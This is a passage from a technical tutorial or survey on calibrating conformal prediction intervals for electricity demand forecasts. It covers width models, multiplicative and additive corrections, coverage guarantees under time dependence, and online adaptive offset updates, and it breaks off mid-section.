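The Gaussian likelihood behind the variance heads of Jordahn and colleagues is one way to fit it. Another is the likelihood of the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. For a residual r, its loss is

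log w + |r|/w.

For cases with mean absolute error M, the derivative of the expected Laplace loss is 1/w − M/w², which is zero at w = M. Fitting w to |r| with an absolute-error loss gives the median error size instead. For normal errors, the 90% half-width is 2.06 times the mean error size or 2.44 times the median, and calibration sets the factor in either case. The choice of loss matters more for how strongly outliers affect the fit. An error of 3,000 MW counts as much as a hundred errors of 300 MW in the Gaussian loss, and as much as ten in the Laplace loss. Predicting log w keeps w positive, as required.

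Fitting a scale model uses the size of every error, while fitting a quantile model with the pinball loss uses only whether each error is above or below the width. The same scale model also works for every nominal level. But unlike the quantile model, it assumes that r/w has the same distribution at all feature values, so that a single q works for all of them.

You can check this on later data by sorting the cases by predicted scale, cutting them into five groups and computing the 90% quantile of |r|/w in each. One q is enough if the five values are close, but the pinball model is the better choice if they rise or fall steadily. Huang and Qiu included no scale model among their baselines, so their results don't show which of the two models makes better use of the features.

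### The calibrators of the δ-Adapter

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Forecast After the Forecast*, fit both kinds of model to frozen forecasters. Their δ-Adapter attaches small networks to the forecaster's input and output, so it also works when the internal activations are unavailable. Some of these networks improve the forecast itself, and two others produce intervals. The same objectives would work with z as the input.

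The Quantile Calibrator predicts an offset from the forecast for each horizon and each of several quantile levels. It is trained with the pinball loss averaged over all of them. The offsets are monotone, so a higher level never gets a lower offset and the quantiles can't cross. They are also bounded, which keeps the model from producing absurd intervals on unfamiliar inputs. But the bound limits the width of every interval, so with a cap of 1,000 MW, the running example could never reach the 1,316 MW needed in peak hours.

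The Conformal Corrector learns a scale w and then applies split conformal calibration to |r|/w. Its published training objective is

|r|/w + λw²,

where the constant λ > 0 stops the widths from growing without limit. It looks much like the Laplace loss, but the different penalty has a large effect. For cases with mean absolute error M, the derivative of the expected objective is −M/w² + 2λw, which is zero when

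w³ = M/(2λ).

The best width is therefore proportional to the cube root of the error size, so it only doubles when errors are eight times as large.

In the running example, peak errors are four times the size of quiet ones, so the peak width is only 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59 times the quiet width. The table shows the results after calibration to 90% overall coverage.

| Widths | Half-width, quiet / peak (MW) | Coverage, quiet hours | Coverage, peak hours | Average length (MW) |
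|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 829 / 829 | ~100% | 70% | 1,658 |
| Cube root of error size | 538 / 854 | 99% | 71% | 1,287 |
| Proportional to error size | 329 / 1,316 | 90% | 90% | 1,316 |

The cube-root widths leave peak coverage almost as poor as a constant width does. But they give the shortest intervals on average, so they would rank first in a comparison of average length at equal overall coverage.

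Calibration can't correct this, because it multiplies every width by the same q and leaves the ratio of 1.59 unchanged. It does correct the overall level of the widths, which also corrects for any poor choice of λ. Calibrating quiet and peak hours separately would correct the ratio between those two groups, but not the relative widths within each group.

Regularizing the widths further does not make them proportional to the error size either. A penalty on abrupt changes between neighboring hours flattens them more, and a penalty proportional to w raises the power from a third to at most a half. Any implementation can be tested, whatever its code adds to the printed formula, by grouping later cases by predicted width and plotting the logarithm of each group's average width against the logarithm of its average error size. A slope near 1 indicates that the widths are proportional to the error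 size, and a slope near 1/3 indicates the cube root. The best remedy is to replace λw² with log w. For a model already trained, cubing the widths before calibration also works in principle, but it turns a 10% error in w into one of about 33%.

The δ-Adapter's coverage results are hard to interpret. Liang, Li and colleagues compared their two calibrators with three established methods and reported that theirs had the highest coverage. But wider intervals always cover more, so coverage should be judged by its distance from the nominal level. In their plots of single forecasts, the Quantile Calibrator covers about 0.73 of the outcomes in one window (70 of 96 steps), and the Conformal Corrector covers about 0.68 in several (65 of 96). Either would be about right for a 70% interval but well short for a 90% interval, which should cover about 86 steps on average. A few windows can't establish average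 coverage, because errors within a window are correlated and many steps can miss together.

Liang, Li and colleagues recommend the Conformal Corrector when coverage must hold at a stated level, since only that method includes a conformal step. They recommend the Quantile Calibrator when a user needs several levels at once. In their examples, the Quantile Calibrator's intervals tend to be slightly wider.

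### How large the width model should be

Huang and Qiu tested hidden sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024 on seven datasets with three forecasters. Coverage moved by at most 1.4 percentage points, and average interval length usually changed by a few percent, in no consistent direction. The largest size gave intervals 11% longer than the smallest on solar power with one forecaster, and 9% shorter on a transformer dataset with another, where coverage also fell by 1.2 points. Replacing the plain network with a recurrent one shortened the intervals by 4% on solar power and lengthened them by 10% on another transformer dataset. These results show that a larger network brings little benefit, but they are weaker evidence about its risks, because every run included the online offset, which would hide most of the coverage lost to overfitting.

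The operator has 512 features, 24 horizons and two years (730 days) of demand data for fitting. A single linear layer would have about 12,000 weights, and a network of FFDCI's size would have about 400,000. It makes sense to start with the linear layer and then try one hidden layer of 32 units, which has about 17,000 weights and can represent errors that grow in both cold and hot weather. The larger model is worth keeping only if its pinball loss is lower on later data. A penalty on large weights helps both models.

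### One model or one per horizon

FFDCI uses one network with a separate output for each horizon. The hidden layers learn from all horizons together, which suits errors that change gradually with the horizon. Twenty-four separate models would need 24 times the weights, and their interval widths could jump between adjacent hours even when the error size barely changes.

Sharing a model across variables is riskier. Two of Huang and Qiu's baselines allow a fairly clean comparison, because both predict error quantiles from the last 20 known residuals with otherwise identical settings. LPCI fits one model to all variables and uses an identifier to distinguish them, while SPCI fits a separate model to each variable and horizon. SPCI had higher coverage on the worst-covered variable in all 12 datasets, ranging from 73% to 88%, against 44% to 79% for LPCI. On nine of the datasets, their average interval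 lengths were within 2% of each other.

A shared model on the features should do better than LPCI, since z describes each zone's recent demand as well as its identity. The operator should still check coverage in each zone. As a simple precaution, the operator can divide each zone's residuals by that zone's typical error before fitting, then multiply the widths by it afterwards. Otherwise a zone with errors ten times as large contributes ten times as much to the loss, and the model fits the zones with smaller errors poorly.

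### Few errors to learn from at 95% and 99%

Of the 17,520 errors per horizon in the fitting set, about 1,750 lie beyond the 90% quantile, 880 beyond the 95% quantile and 175 beyond the 99% quantile. But large errors come in runs. If a run lasts six hours on average, the 175 come from about 30 episodes, perhaps a few heat waves, some storms and a holiday or two. A network with 512 inputs can easily separate 30 episodes by accidental details. The pinball loss at 99% also encourages this, because it weights a megawatt of shortfall 99 times as heavily as a megawatt of excess.

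It is safer for the operator to fit a scale, or the 90% quantile, on the features, because there is plenty of data to estimate either, and then find the single factor that brings coverage to 99%. This assumes that the error distribution has the same shape everywhere, and differences in shape matter more at higher coverage levels. Suppose quiet hours have normal errors and peak hours have Laplace errors with the same mean absolute error. Peak intervals should then be 12% wider than quiet ones at the 90% level and 43% wider at the 99% level, but the scale model gives both the same width.

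## Calibrating the fitted widths on data held back

A width model trained with the pinball loss covers close to 90% of the errors in its fitting set almost automatically. If the model has a constant term for each horizon, training moves that constant until about a tenth of the fitting errors lie above the width. Good coverage on the fitting set is therefore weak evidence of good coverage on new data. Huang and Qiu's fitted widths were too narrow on new data for all 12 datasets. Other models can produce intervals that are too wide. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, trained models to output the 5% and 95% quantiles on 11 regression datasets. Without correction, the neural networks covered 88.5% of outcomes on average and the random forests 92.6%. A scale model isn't trained to predict the 90% quantile.

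The operator's calibration set is the year 2023, which played no part in training either model. For each horizon, the operator runs both models on the n calibration cases, compares each predicted half-width w with the actual error size |y − ŷ|, and computes one number that corrects all future widths at that horizon.

### Scaling and adding

Scale models use the multiplicative correction. It ranks the ratios |y − ŷ|/w and takes the k-th smallest as q, with the same k as in the fixed-width recipe. The new interval is ŷ ± q·w.

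The additive correction computes an excess, |y − ŷ| − w, for each held-back case. The excess is negative when the outcome lies inside the fitted interval. If Q is the k-th smallest excess, the new interval is ŷ ± (w + Q).

For a small zone of the grid, the width model might predict a half-width of 10 MW at night and 40 MW at peak. If the k-th case in both rankings is a peak hour with an error of 44 MW, its ratio is 1.1, so scaling gives half-widths of 11 MW at night and 44 MW at peak. Its excess is 4 MW, so adding gives 14 MW and 44 MW. Scaling keeps the peak width at four times the night width, while adding widens the night interval by 40% and the peak interval by 10%.

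The two rankings usually select different cases. A night error of 12 MW, with a ratio of 1.2 and an excess of 2 MW, ranks above the 44 MW peak error by ratio but below it by excess. Peak hours take most of the top places in the ranking by excess because their errors are large in megawatts.

Which correction is better depends on how the fitted widths are wrong. The table is again for the whole grid, where the correct 90% half-widths are 329 MW in quiet hours and 1,316 MW at peak. Each correction reaches 90% coverage overall.

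| Fitted half-widths, quiet / peak (MW) | Correction | Corrected half-widths (MW) | Coverage, quiet / peak | Average length (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 / 1,200 (9% too small) | × 1.10 | 329 / 1,316 | 90% / 90% | 1,316 |
| | + 40 | 340 / 1,240 | 91% / 88% | 1,279 |
| 229 / 1,216 (100 MW too small) | × 1.33 | 304 / 1,615 | 87% / 96% | 1,482 |
| | + 100 | 329 / 1,316 | 90% / 90% | 1,316 |
| 160 / 638 (mean error size) | × 2.06 | 329 / 1,316 | 90% / 90% | 1,316 |
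| | + 286 | 445 / 924 | 97% / 75% | 1,210 |

A scale model needs the multiplicative correction, because adding a constant to its output undoes much of what it learned, even though the average interval gets shorter. If a model already predicts the 90% quantile, the correction is usually small, and the choice between multiplying and adding matters less. Multiplying is still the natural default, since errors tend to grow in proportion to demand.

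Scaling works badly when some fitted widths are close to zero. A predicted width of 0.5 MW and an error of 15 MW give a ratio of 30, and if more than a tenth of the cases have ratios that high, the correction multiplies every interval by 30 or more. Romano and colleagues added a constant to the predicted scale before dividing, which improved their results considerably. With a constant of 2 MW, the small zone's widths become 12.6 and 44 MW. The additive correction can fail when the fitted widths are too long. If Q is −12 MW, a night half-width of 10 MW becomes −2 MW and the interval is empty.

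The operator can compare the corrections within the fitting set by fitting on 2021, correcting on the first half of 2022, and checking coverage by predicted width on the second half. Choosing the correction that looks better on the 2023 data would make those data part of the fitting.

### Conformalized quantile regression

The additive correction comes from conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues designed for models with separate lower and upper bounds. If the fitted interval runs from l to u, the score of a calibration case is

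E = max(l − y, y − u).

The score E is the distance from y to the nearer of the bounds l and u, positive when y is outside the interval and negative when it is inside. The corrected interval runs from l − Q to u + Q, where Q is the k-th smallest score. Because scores can be negative, Q can be too, and the correction then shortens intervals that were too long. For a symmetric interval ŷ ± w, E equals the excess |y − ŷ| − w.

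On the hot evenings of the earlier example, a forecast of 18,000 MW has a fitted interval from 17,615 to 19,382 MW. An outcome of 19,500 MW scores 118 MW, one of 17,500 MW scores 115 MW, and one of 19,000 MW scores −382 MW. The multiplicative correction of Kivaranovic and colleagues gives the two misses very different scores. It divides the outcome's distance from the forecast by the distance from the forecast to the bound on the same side, which gives 1,500/1,382 ≈ 1.09 for the high outcome and 500/385 ≈ 1.30 for the low one. This correction requires the forecast to lie strictly between the bounds, which a forecast of the mean may not do.

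On the 11 datasets, Romano and colleagues' networks with an additive correction covered 90.1% of outcomes at an average length of 1.40, in units of the mean absolute outcome. Constant-width intervals had an average length of 2.16, and intervals from a scale model with a multiplicative correction had 1.81. This comparison doesn't settle which correction suits a frozen forecaster, because the scale model learned from the forecaster's own training residuals, which are too small. Romano and colleagues say that this makes its widths less adaptive. A scale model fitted on held-out errors avoids this problem.

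They also give a version that calibrates the two bounds separately, each at its own error rate. With 5% on each side, the chance that demand exceeds the upper bound is at most 5%. An operator worried about shortages may prefer this guarantee to a shorter interval. In their experiments, separate calibration lengthened the networks' intervals from 1.40 to 1.58 on average.

### What the guarantee promises

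The fixed-width proof ranks absolute residuals, but it works equally well for ratios, excesses or any other score that the operator computes in the same way for every case. Suppose that the operator finishes both models before using the calibration set, and that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Then either correction keeps the guarantee of the fixed-width recipe,

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

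where the upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the probability lies between 90% and 90.1%.

Marginal coverage does not depend on the quality of the width model. Suppose a width model has the running example backwards, with a half-width of 1,200 MW in quiet hours and 300 MW at peak. The multiplicative correction multiplies both by 2.76, which gives ±3,316 MW in quiet hours and ±829 MW at peak. Coverage is still 90% overall, with nearly 100% in quiet hours and 70% at peak, the same as with a constant width. But the average interval is 4,975 MW long, compared with 1,316 MW for the correct widths. The features affect the length of the intervals and how the misses are spread across hours, but not marginal coverage, so a measured coverage of 90% is no evidence that the width model has learned anything.

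### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

The operator draws one calibration set and then uses the resulting correction for months. The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that could have occurred, and Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, describe the variation around that average. Suppose that the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution with distribution function F. A cutoff q then covers a share F(q) of future cases. Since F turns each score into a uniform number between 0 and 1, F(q) is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage, and its variance is

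k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

For a 90% target this gives:

| Independent calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.2 points | 77.9% to 97.9% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 83.6% to 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88.1% to 91.8% |
| 8,760 | 0.3 points | 89.4% to 90.6% |

With 30 cases, as Ramos and colleagues calculate, there is about a 15% chance that coverage falls below 85%.

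To guard against an unlucky calibration set, an operator can pick a slightly higher rank. With 1,000 calibration cases, the standard method uses the 901st smallest score. Using the 917th gives coverage of at least 90% for more than 95% of calibration sets, but the intervals are somewhat longer. Kivaranovic and colleagues get a similar guarantee by training networks at K different quantile levels and keeping the one with the narrowest intervals among those whose coverage on the held-out data reaches the target. With n independent held-out cases, the probability that the chosen network's true coverage falls more than ε short of the target is at most K·exp(−2ε²n). For ten levels, a margin of two percentage points and a 5% risk, this requires about 6,600 cases.

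Holding back more data for calibration can leave less for fitting, but this matters less when the forecaster needs no training on the operator's series. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, used pretrained models without further training and kept most of each series for calibration. Calibration was more stable than with statistical models and gradient-boosted trees, and the advantage was largest where data were scarce. They used constant widths, so fitting a width model would need some of the calibration data.

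### Why consecutive hours count for fewer cases

The last row of the table treats a year as 8,760 independent hours. Real misses come in runs, and each further miss in a run adds little information about how often misses happen.

Write I for the indicator of a hit, equal to 1 when the error is below the true 90% quantile and 0 otherwise. The variance of coverage depends on the sum of all its covariances over time,

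σ² = Σₕ Cov(I₀, Iₕ), with h running over all positive and negative lags.

For independent cases, only the term h = 0 remains, and σ² = α(1 − α) = 0.09. Positively correlated hits add positive terms, so n hours are equivalent to about n × 0.09/σ² independent hours. If the correlation between hits falls by a tenth with each hour that separates them, σ² is 19 times as large. The year is then equivalent to about 460 independent hours, and the standard deviation of coverage rises from 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

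In *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) proved a central limit theorem for the coverage measured over a test period, which varies with both the calibration set and the test set. With n calibration cases and m test cases, the measured coverage has a standard error of σ√(1/n + 1/m). They also applied their methods to day-ahead demand forecasts for New England. Calibrating on 2024 data gave intervals with a constant half-width of 549 MW, which contained the actual demand in 91.2% of the hours of 2025.

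The measured coverage of 91.2% is within the range expected for a 90% target once dependence between hours is taken into account. If the hours were exchangeable, measured coverage would lie between 89.1% and 90.9% in 95% of cases, and a standard test would reject the target. To allow for dependence, Zhai and colleagues took all 7,913 pairs of adjacent 424-hour blocks within 2024, calibrated on the first block of each pair and measured coverage on the second. They then scaled the resulting spread to a full year, using an estimate of how slowly the dependence fades. This gave a range of 84.4% to 93.5%, about as wide as if each year had only 330 independent hours.

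The scaling assumes a model in which correlations die out so slowly that their sum is infinite. With the estimated parameter, halving the spread of measured coverage would take about 14 times as much data, compared with four times as much for independent cases. One year of data may not fit that model exactly, but the standard formula can be far off even when the model doesn't hold. In two simulated volatility models with ordinary short memory, 5%-level tests that ignored dependence gave false alarms in 16% and 32% of runs.

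### What remains of the guarantee under dependence

Wider variation around the target would matter less if coverage still averaged 90%. Exchangeability no longer ensures this, but *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) shows that average coverage can stay close to 90% and bounds the shortfall.

They put the n calibration scores and the new score in time order and measure how much it matters which score comes last. For example, with ten scores, of which S₁₀ is the new one, they can leave out five from the middle and compare the list (S₁, S₂, S₈, S₉, S₁₀) with the list (S₉, S₁₀, S₁, S₂, S₃). The first list ends with the new score and the second with the calibration score S₃. For independent data the two lists have the same distribution. For a time series the distributions differ, but only slightly if scores five steps apart are nearly independent.

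In general, the comparison deletes τ scores and puts the k-th score last. The switch coefficient Ψ is the total variation distance between the two lists, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that their distributions give to any one event. Write Ψ̄(τ) for its average over all k. The theorem, for models trained on separate data, is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + Ψ̄(τ)].

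The proof has three steps:

1. Deleting τ of the n + 1 scores barely moves their 90% quantile, and this costs at most τ/(n + 1) in coverage.
2. Replacing the first list by the second changes the probability that the last score lies below the quantile by at most Ψ.
3. After averaging over k, every score has had its turn in last place, and by definition at least 90% of any set of scores lie at or below their own 90% quantile.

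Widening the gap τ increases the first term and usually shrinks the second. If the scores are exchangeable, Ψ̄ is zero even without a gap, and the ordinary guarantee holds. For a stationary series, whose statistical behavior doesn't change over time, Ψ̄(τ) is at most twice the β-mixing coefficient, which measures how far the past is from being independent of everything more than τ steps later. Trends, regime changes and very persistent dependence make Ψ̄ large.

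If the scores are stationary, and independent once they are more than t steps apart, the second term of the bound vanishes at τ = t, so coverage falls short by at most t/(n + 1). Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues had earlier proved a bound for stationary mixing series by another method in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2024). Their proof requires the share of calibration scores below any cutoff to be close to its true value. Because that share fluctuates randomly, their bound on the shortfall is of order √(t/n), up to logarithmic factors. The table compares the two bounds for a year of hourly scores.

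| Scores independent beyond | Barber and Pananjady | Order of the earlier bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day (t = 24) | 0.3 points | 5 points |
| 1 week (t = 168) | 1.9 points | 14 points |
| 30 days (t = 720) | 8.2 points | 29 points |

In Barber and Pananjady's simulations with moving averages, the actual loss of coverage also appeared proportional to t/n. But with only 100 hours of calibration data and dependence that lasts one day, the bound allows a loss of 24 percentage points and is of little use.

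This explains why the plain recipe often does well on time series, and it fits the New England result. Dependence may shift average coverage by a fraction of a percentage point while making coverage in individual years vary over a range of nine points.

A forecaster that reads the previous 168 hours can pass dependence from its inputs on to its errors. If we know only that demand values more than a day apart are independent, and not that the errors are, the bound for a year of data grows from 0.3 to 2.2 points. When the calibration set directly follows the training data, its first scores may also depend on the trained models. Barber and Pananjady handle this by ignoring the first τ* scores in the analysis, which loosens the bound by about α·τ*/n plus a mixing term. The eight-day gap between the fitting and calibration sets serves the same purpose.

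The bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Barber and Pananjady construct a stationary series that, with probability b/4, climbs steadily, so that the new score almost always exceeds every calibration score. Otherwise, its scores are independent. Coverage is then 90% × (1 − b/4), or 85.5% for b = 0.2, while the theorem allows a loss of at most b. Demand forecasts could behave similarly if their errors began to drift slowly in some years but not in others.

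The bound can also be far too pessimistic. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* gives an example in which each value is half the previous one plus a coin flip worth 0 or 1. The binary digits of any value record all the earlier flips, so the past and the distant future never become independent in the sense of mixing. The switch coefficient is therefore 1 at every gap, and both bounds are uninformative. On a closely related series, however, Zhai and colleagues measured 88.8% coverage with 32 calibration cases and 90.2% with 4,096. Their bound measures dependence as the change in the chance that a later score exceeds a cutoff when one past random shock is changed. It covers such series but shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/3) or, under an extra condition, n^(−1/2).

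Barber and Pananjady's theorem holds for any series, but the losses calculated above assume a stationary one. Electricity demand has daily and yearly cycles, which can make the switch coefficient large. Calibrating each hour of the day separately removes the daily cycle and leaves 365 cases per hour. If their scores were stationary, a dependence of one week could lower coverage by up to 7/366, again 1.9 points. A full calibration year contains every season but can't reflect later changes. In simulations with sudden changes and gradual drift, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, found that ordinary split conformal intervals lost a lot of coverage, while versions that gave recent cases more weight stayed closer to the target. The other remedy is to update the correction as outcomes arrive. This replaces the guarantee for a new case with one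 for the long-run share of misses, which does not ensure coverage in every shorter period (*conformalForecast*, 2026).

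## Adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive

A correction computed on 2023 data stays the same throughout 2024, even if a new industrial site or a hot summer makes the errors larger. Online methods check whether each interval was wide enough once the outcome is known, and adjust later intervals accordingly.

### Updating the level

Most later work builds on adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced. ACI keeps the calibration scores and changes the level at which it takes their quantile. At time t it uses the 1 − αₜ quantile, where αₜ starts at α and then follows

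αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

with errₜ = 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. At a 90% target, a miss then lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine hits, so the level stays put on average only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

If αₜ falls below 0, the interval is infinite and the next outcome must be a hit. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and the next outcome must be a miss. So αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. It follows that after T steps the miss rate differs from α by at most

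(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT),

whatever the data. Here that is 181/T, or about two percentage points after a year of hourly outcomes.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They showed results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. When the score was the error divided by the predicted variance, ACI's coverage of these four over 500-day windows varied no more than it would if misses were independent. With the plain error as the score, coverage varied much more. Online updating therefore works best with a good width model and doesn't replace one.

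### Adding an offset to the predicted width

Huang and Qiu adjust the width directly. Their half-width is q̂ₜ + aₜ, where q̂ₜ is the width model's output and aₜ is an offset that starts at zero and follows

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(err − α).

Each variable and horizon has its own offset, which increases by γ(1 − α) when an outcome lands outside the interval and decreases by γα when it lands inside. The paper's pseudocode has the sign reversed, so copying it produces intervals that widen after every outcome they contain, without limit.

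With γ = 0.002 and α = 0.1, a miss raises the half-width by 0.0018 and a hit lowers it by 0.0002. These amounts are in the standardized units of the benchmark datasets, where average half-widths were mostly between 0.5 and 0.85. If demand has a standard deviation of 3,000 MW, the changes are 5.4 MW and 0.6 MW.

Widening the half-width by 0.1, or 300 MW, therefore takes at least 56 misses in a row. In practice it takes much longer. If coverage has dropped to 80%, the offset rises by only 0.0002 per step on average, so a rise of 0.1 takes at least 500 hourly outcomes, or about three weeks.

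### Outcomes that arrive late

The operator can score a j-step-ahead forecast only j steps after issuing it. Gibbs and Candès assumed immediate feedback and left delays as an open problem. Huang and Qiu handle the delay by using each new outcome to update the current offset, even though that outcome belongs to an interval issued j steps earlier.

When a heat wave begins, the 24-hour-ahead intervals for the next day have already been issued, and no update can widen them. After the offset reaches the right level, misses from older intervals keep arriving and push it too far. With j = 96 and γ = 0.002, these late misses can raise the offset by as much as 96 × 0.0018 = 0.17, about a third of a half-width of 0.5.

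El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyze a version of ACI that avoids this overshoot:

αₜ₊ⱼ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The level for a new interval depends only on the level and outcome j steps earlier. This is equivalent to running j separate copies of ACI in rotation, each with no delay in its feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also suggests running such copies when outcomes arrive late.

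For hourly forecasts with a 24-hour horizon, there is one copy for each hour of the day. Today's outcome at 6 p.m. changes only the interval for 6 p.m. tomorrow, so coverage converges to 90% separately for each hour. But each copy is updated only once a day, so the bound on how far its miss rate can be from 10% is 24 times as large. With γ = 0.005, that bound is still 50 percentage points after a year.

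Delay has a smaller worst-case effect with a single running level. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), the numerator of the bound grows from about 0.12 to 0.16 when the delay increases from one step to five, at γ = 0.01.

### The long-run coverage theorem

Huang and Qiu's first theorem assumes that errors and predicted quantiles never exceed some bound M. After T steps, coverage at horizon j then differs from 1 − α by at most

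2[(M + γ)/(γT) + (j + 1)/T].

The proof uses a telescoping sum. Each scored outcome changes the offset by γ(err − α). Adding up these changes over N scored outcomes cancels all the intermediate offsets and leaves

a_end − a_start = γ Σ(err − α).

Since the offset starts at zero, dividing by γN gives

miss rate − α = a_end/(γN).

The miss rate therefore approaches α as long as the offset stays bounded. The offset stays bounded because when it is above M, the intervals contain every outcome and the update lowers it, and when it is below −M, the intervals are empty and the update raises it.

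Huang and Qiu give ±(M + γ) as the limits on the offset, but their proof doesn't account for misses that arrive late. The offset can be below M when an interval is issued and above M by the time its miss arrives. The correct upper limit is M + γ(j + 1)(1 − α). The theorem still holds because its factor of 2 is large enough to cover the difference.

The bound is very loose in practice. With M = 5, γ = 0.002 and j = 96, it equals about 5,196/T. After 2,880 steps, or 120 days of hourly forecasts, it is 1.8, which is too large to constrain a number between 0 and 1. It reaches one percentage point after about 520,000 steps, or 59 years.

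The exact formula for the miss rate is more useful than the bound. If the offset is 0.1 after 2,880 scored outcomes, the miss rate so far is 10% + 0.1/(0.002 × 2,880), or 11.7%. Each lasting increase of 0.1 in the offset requires 50 more misses than the target allows with γ = 0.002, or 10 more with γ = 0.01, however long the increase takes.

This probably explains part of a weak result on ETTh2, a set of hourly transformer readings, where FFDCI covered only 87.3% of outcomes with γ = 0.002. Raising γ to 0.01 brought coverage above the 88% that Huang and Qiu count as valid, but made the intervals 13% longer.

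The theorem holds however poor the width model is, even if it outputs zero for every case. It does not restrict when the misses occur, so they can still cluster in peak hours, as they do with a constant width.

### Does a better width model give steadier coverage?

Huang and Qiu's second theorem addresses this gap. It concerns the mean absolute coverage error, or MACE, which is the average over time of |P(yₜ ∈ Cₜ) − (1 − α)|. This measure would expose a method that alternates between infinite and empty intervals. The theorem states that for the best step size

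MACE ≤ c √(σ + M(j + 1)/T),

where σ is the root mean square error of the width model's predicted quantiles and c is a constant. So the better the width model, the closer coverage should stay to 90% at each step.

The proof defines a*ₜ as the offset that would give exactly 90% coverage at time t. It treats the update as gradient descent on the pinball loss and proceeds in three steps:

1. Bound how much more pinball loss the actual offsets incur than the ideal ones.
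2. Convert this extra loss into a distance between aₜ and a*ₜ.
3. Convert the distance into a coverage error, assuming that coverage changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of offset.

The first step of the proof needs the gradient at the current offset, but mistakenly substitutes the gradient from j steps earlier, which the update uses. The two can point in opposite directions. For example, at the end of a heat wave, the current offset may already be too large while the latest outcomes to arrive are still misses. Adding two terms to the bound would repair the proof, one for how far the actual offset can move in j steps and one for how far the ideal offset moves. The first term is up to 0.17 here, which is not negligible.

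There is also an algebra error. In the first step, the extra loss grows with the square root of σ, but a later line drops the root. Restoring it changes √σ in the final bound to the fourth root of σ, so halving the width model's error lowers that term by only 16%, compared with 29% in the published version.

The second step needs the error sizes to have a minimum density between the actual and ideal offsets, but this is not one of the theorem's stated assumptions. Where errors are sparse, as in the tails, c can be very large. Since c has no stated value, the theorem gives no numerical limit on the coverage error. The best step size depends on how the ideal offset moves, which the operator cannot observe, and nothing shows that 0.002 is close to the best value.

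I still accept the qualitative conclusion, and the proof suggests a more precise one. The step-to-step change in the ideal offset is what matters, and σ enters only as an upper limit on that change. If a width model is always 500 MW too narrow, σ is large, but the offset has to adapt to the error only once. If the model is 500 MW too narrow at peak and 500 MW too wide at night, the offset can never catch up. Getting the differences between hours right therefore matters more for the width model than getting the overall level right.

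MACE can't be measured directly, so Huang and Qiu measured coverage in windows of 100 steps and averaged its distance from 90%. FFDCI had the smallest distance in most comparisons with ACI and two other online methods. On one set of California traffic counts, the distance was 6.4 points for FFDCI and 7.8 to 8.6 points for the others. On the weather data, it was about 10 points for all four methods, although FFDCI's overall coverage was 89.3%. The distance would be about 2.4 points for perfectly calibrated intervals with independent misses. Clustered misses raise that figure, but probably not to 10.

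### When one offset empties the narrow intervals

A common offset changes every interval by the same number of megawatts, so a negative offset can erase the narrow ones. Suppose forecast errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 50 MW in the 5% of hours that are very calm and 800 MW in the rest. The width model correctly predicts a half-width of 82 MW for the calm hours, but it predicts 1,800 MW for the others, where the right half-width is 1,316 MW.

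Most outcomes are then hits, and the offset falls until one outcome in ten is a miss, at about −250 MW. The half-width in ordinary hours is then 1,550 MW, which covers 94.7% of outcomes. In calm hours the half-width would be negative, so the interval is empty and coverage is zero. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, so the long-run theorem holds, and the update will never correct the lack of coverage in calm hours.

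A multiplicative update is safer. The half-width becomes bₜq̂ₜ, where bₜ starts at 1 and moves by γ(err − α). In this example bₜ settles at about 0.745, which gives 91% coverage in ordinary hours and 78% in calm ones. Coverage is still uneven because the width model has the wrong ratio between ordinary and calm hours, but the calm hours keep usable intervals.

The operator can also apply ACI, which updates the quantile level, to the ratios |y − ŷ|/q̂. The step size then has no units, and the intervals follow the shape of the error distribution. However, *conformalForecast* warns that levels outside 0 to 1 produce infinite or empty intervals. At γ = 0.005, 23 misses in a row push the level from 0.1 to below 0. With a 24-hour delay and a single running level, a full day of hourly misses is enough to make the next intervals infinite.

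When the operator scales intervals in this way, the scale must match the hour being forecast. El Halabi and Brandt simulated errors whose volatility changes over time and found that dividing them by the true current volatility improved the intervals only when the delay was shorter than the time over which volatility persists. When the delay was about three times that long, scaling by the volatility at the target time improved the interval score by about 20% compared with no scaling, while scaling by the current volatility made it worse. The interval score is the interval length plus a penalty for misses, so lower is better. A width model trained on the errors at each horizon is meant to predict the volatility at the target time.

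### Rules that use more than hits and misses

A hit and a miss always move the offset by the same two amounts, so an outcome 10 MW outside the interval has the same effect as one 3,000 MW outside. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, add a term that depends on the distance. Let s be the score, q the current threshold and x = s − q. Their rule, ECI, is

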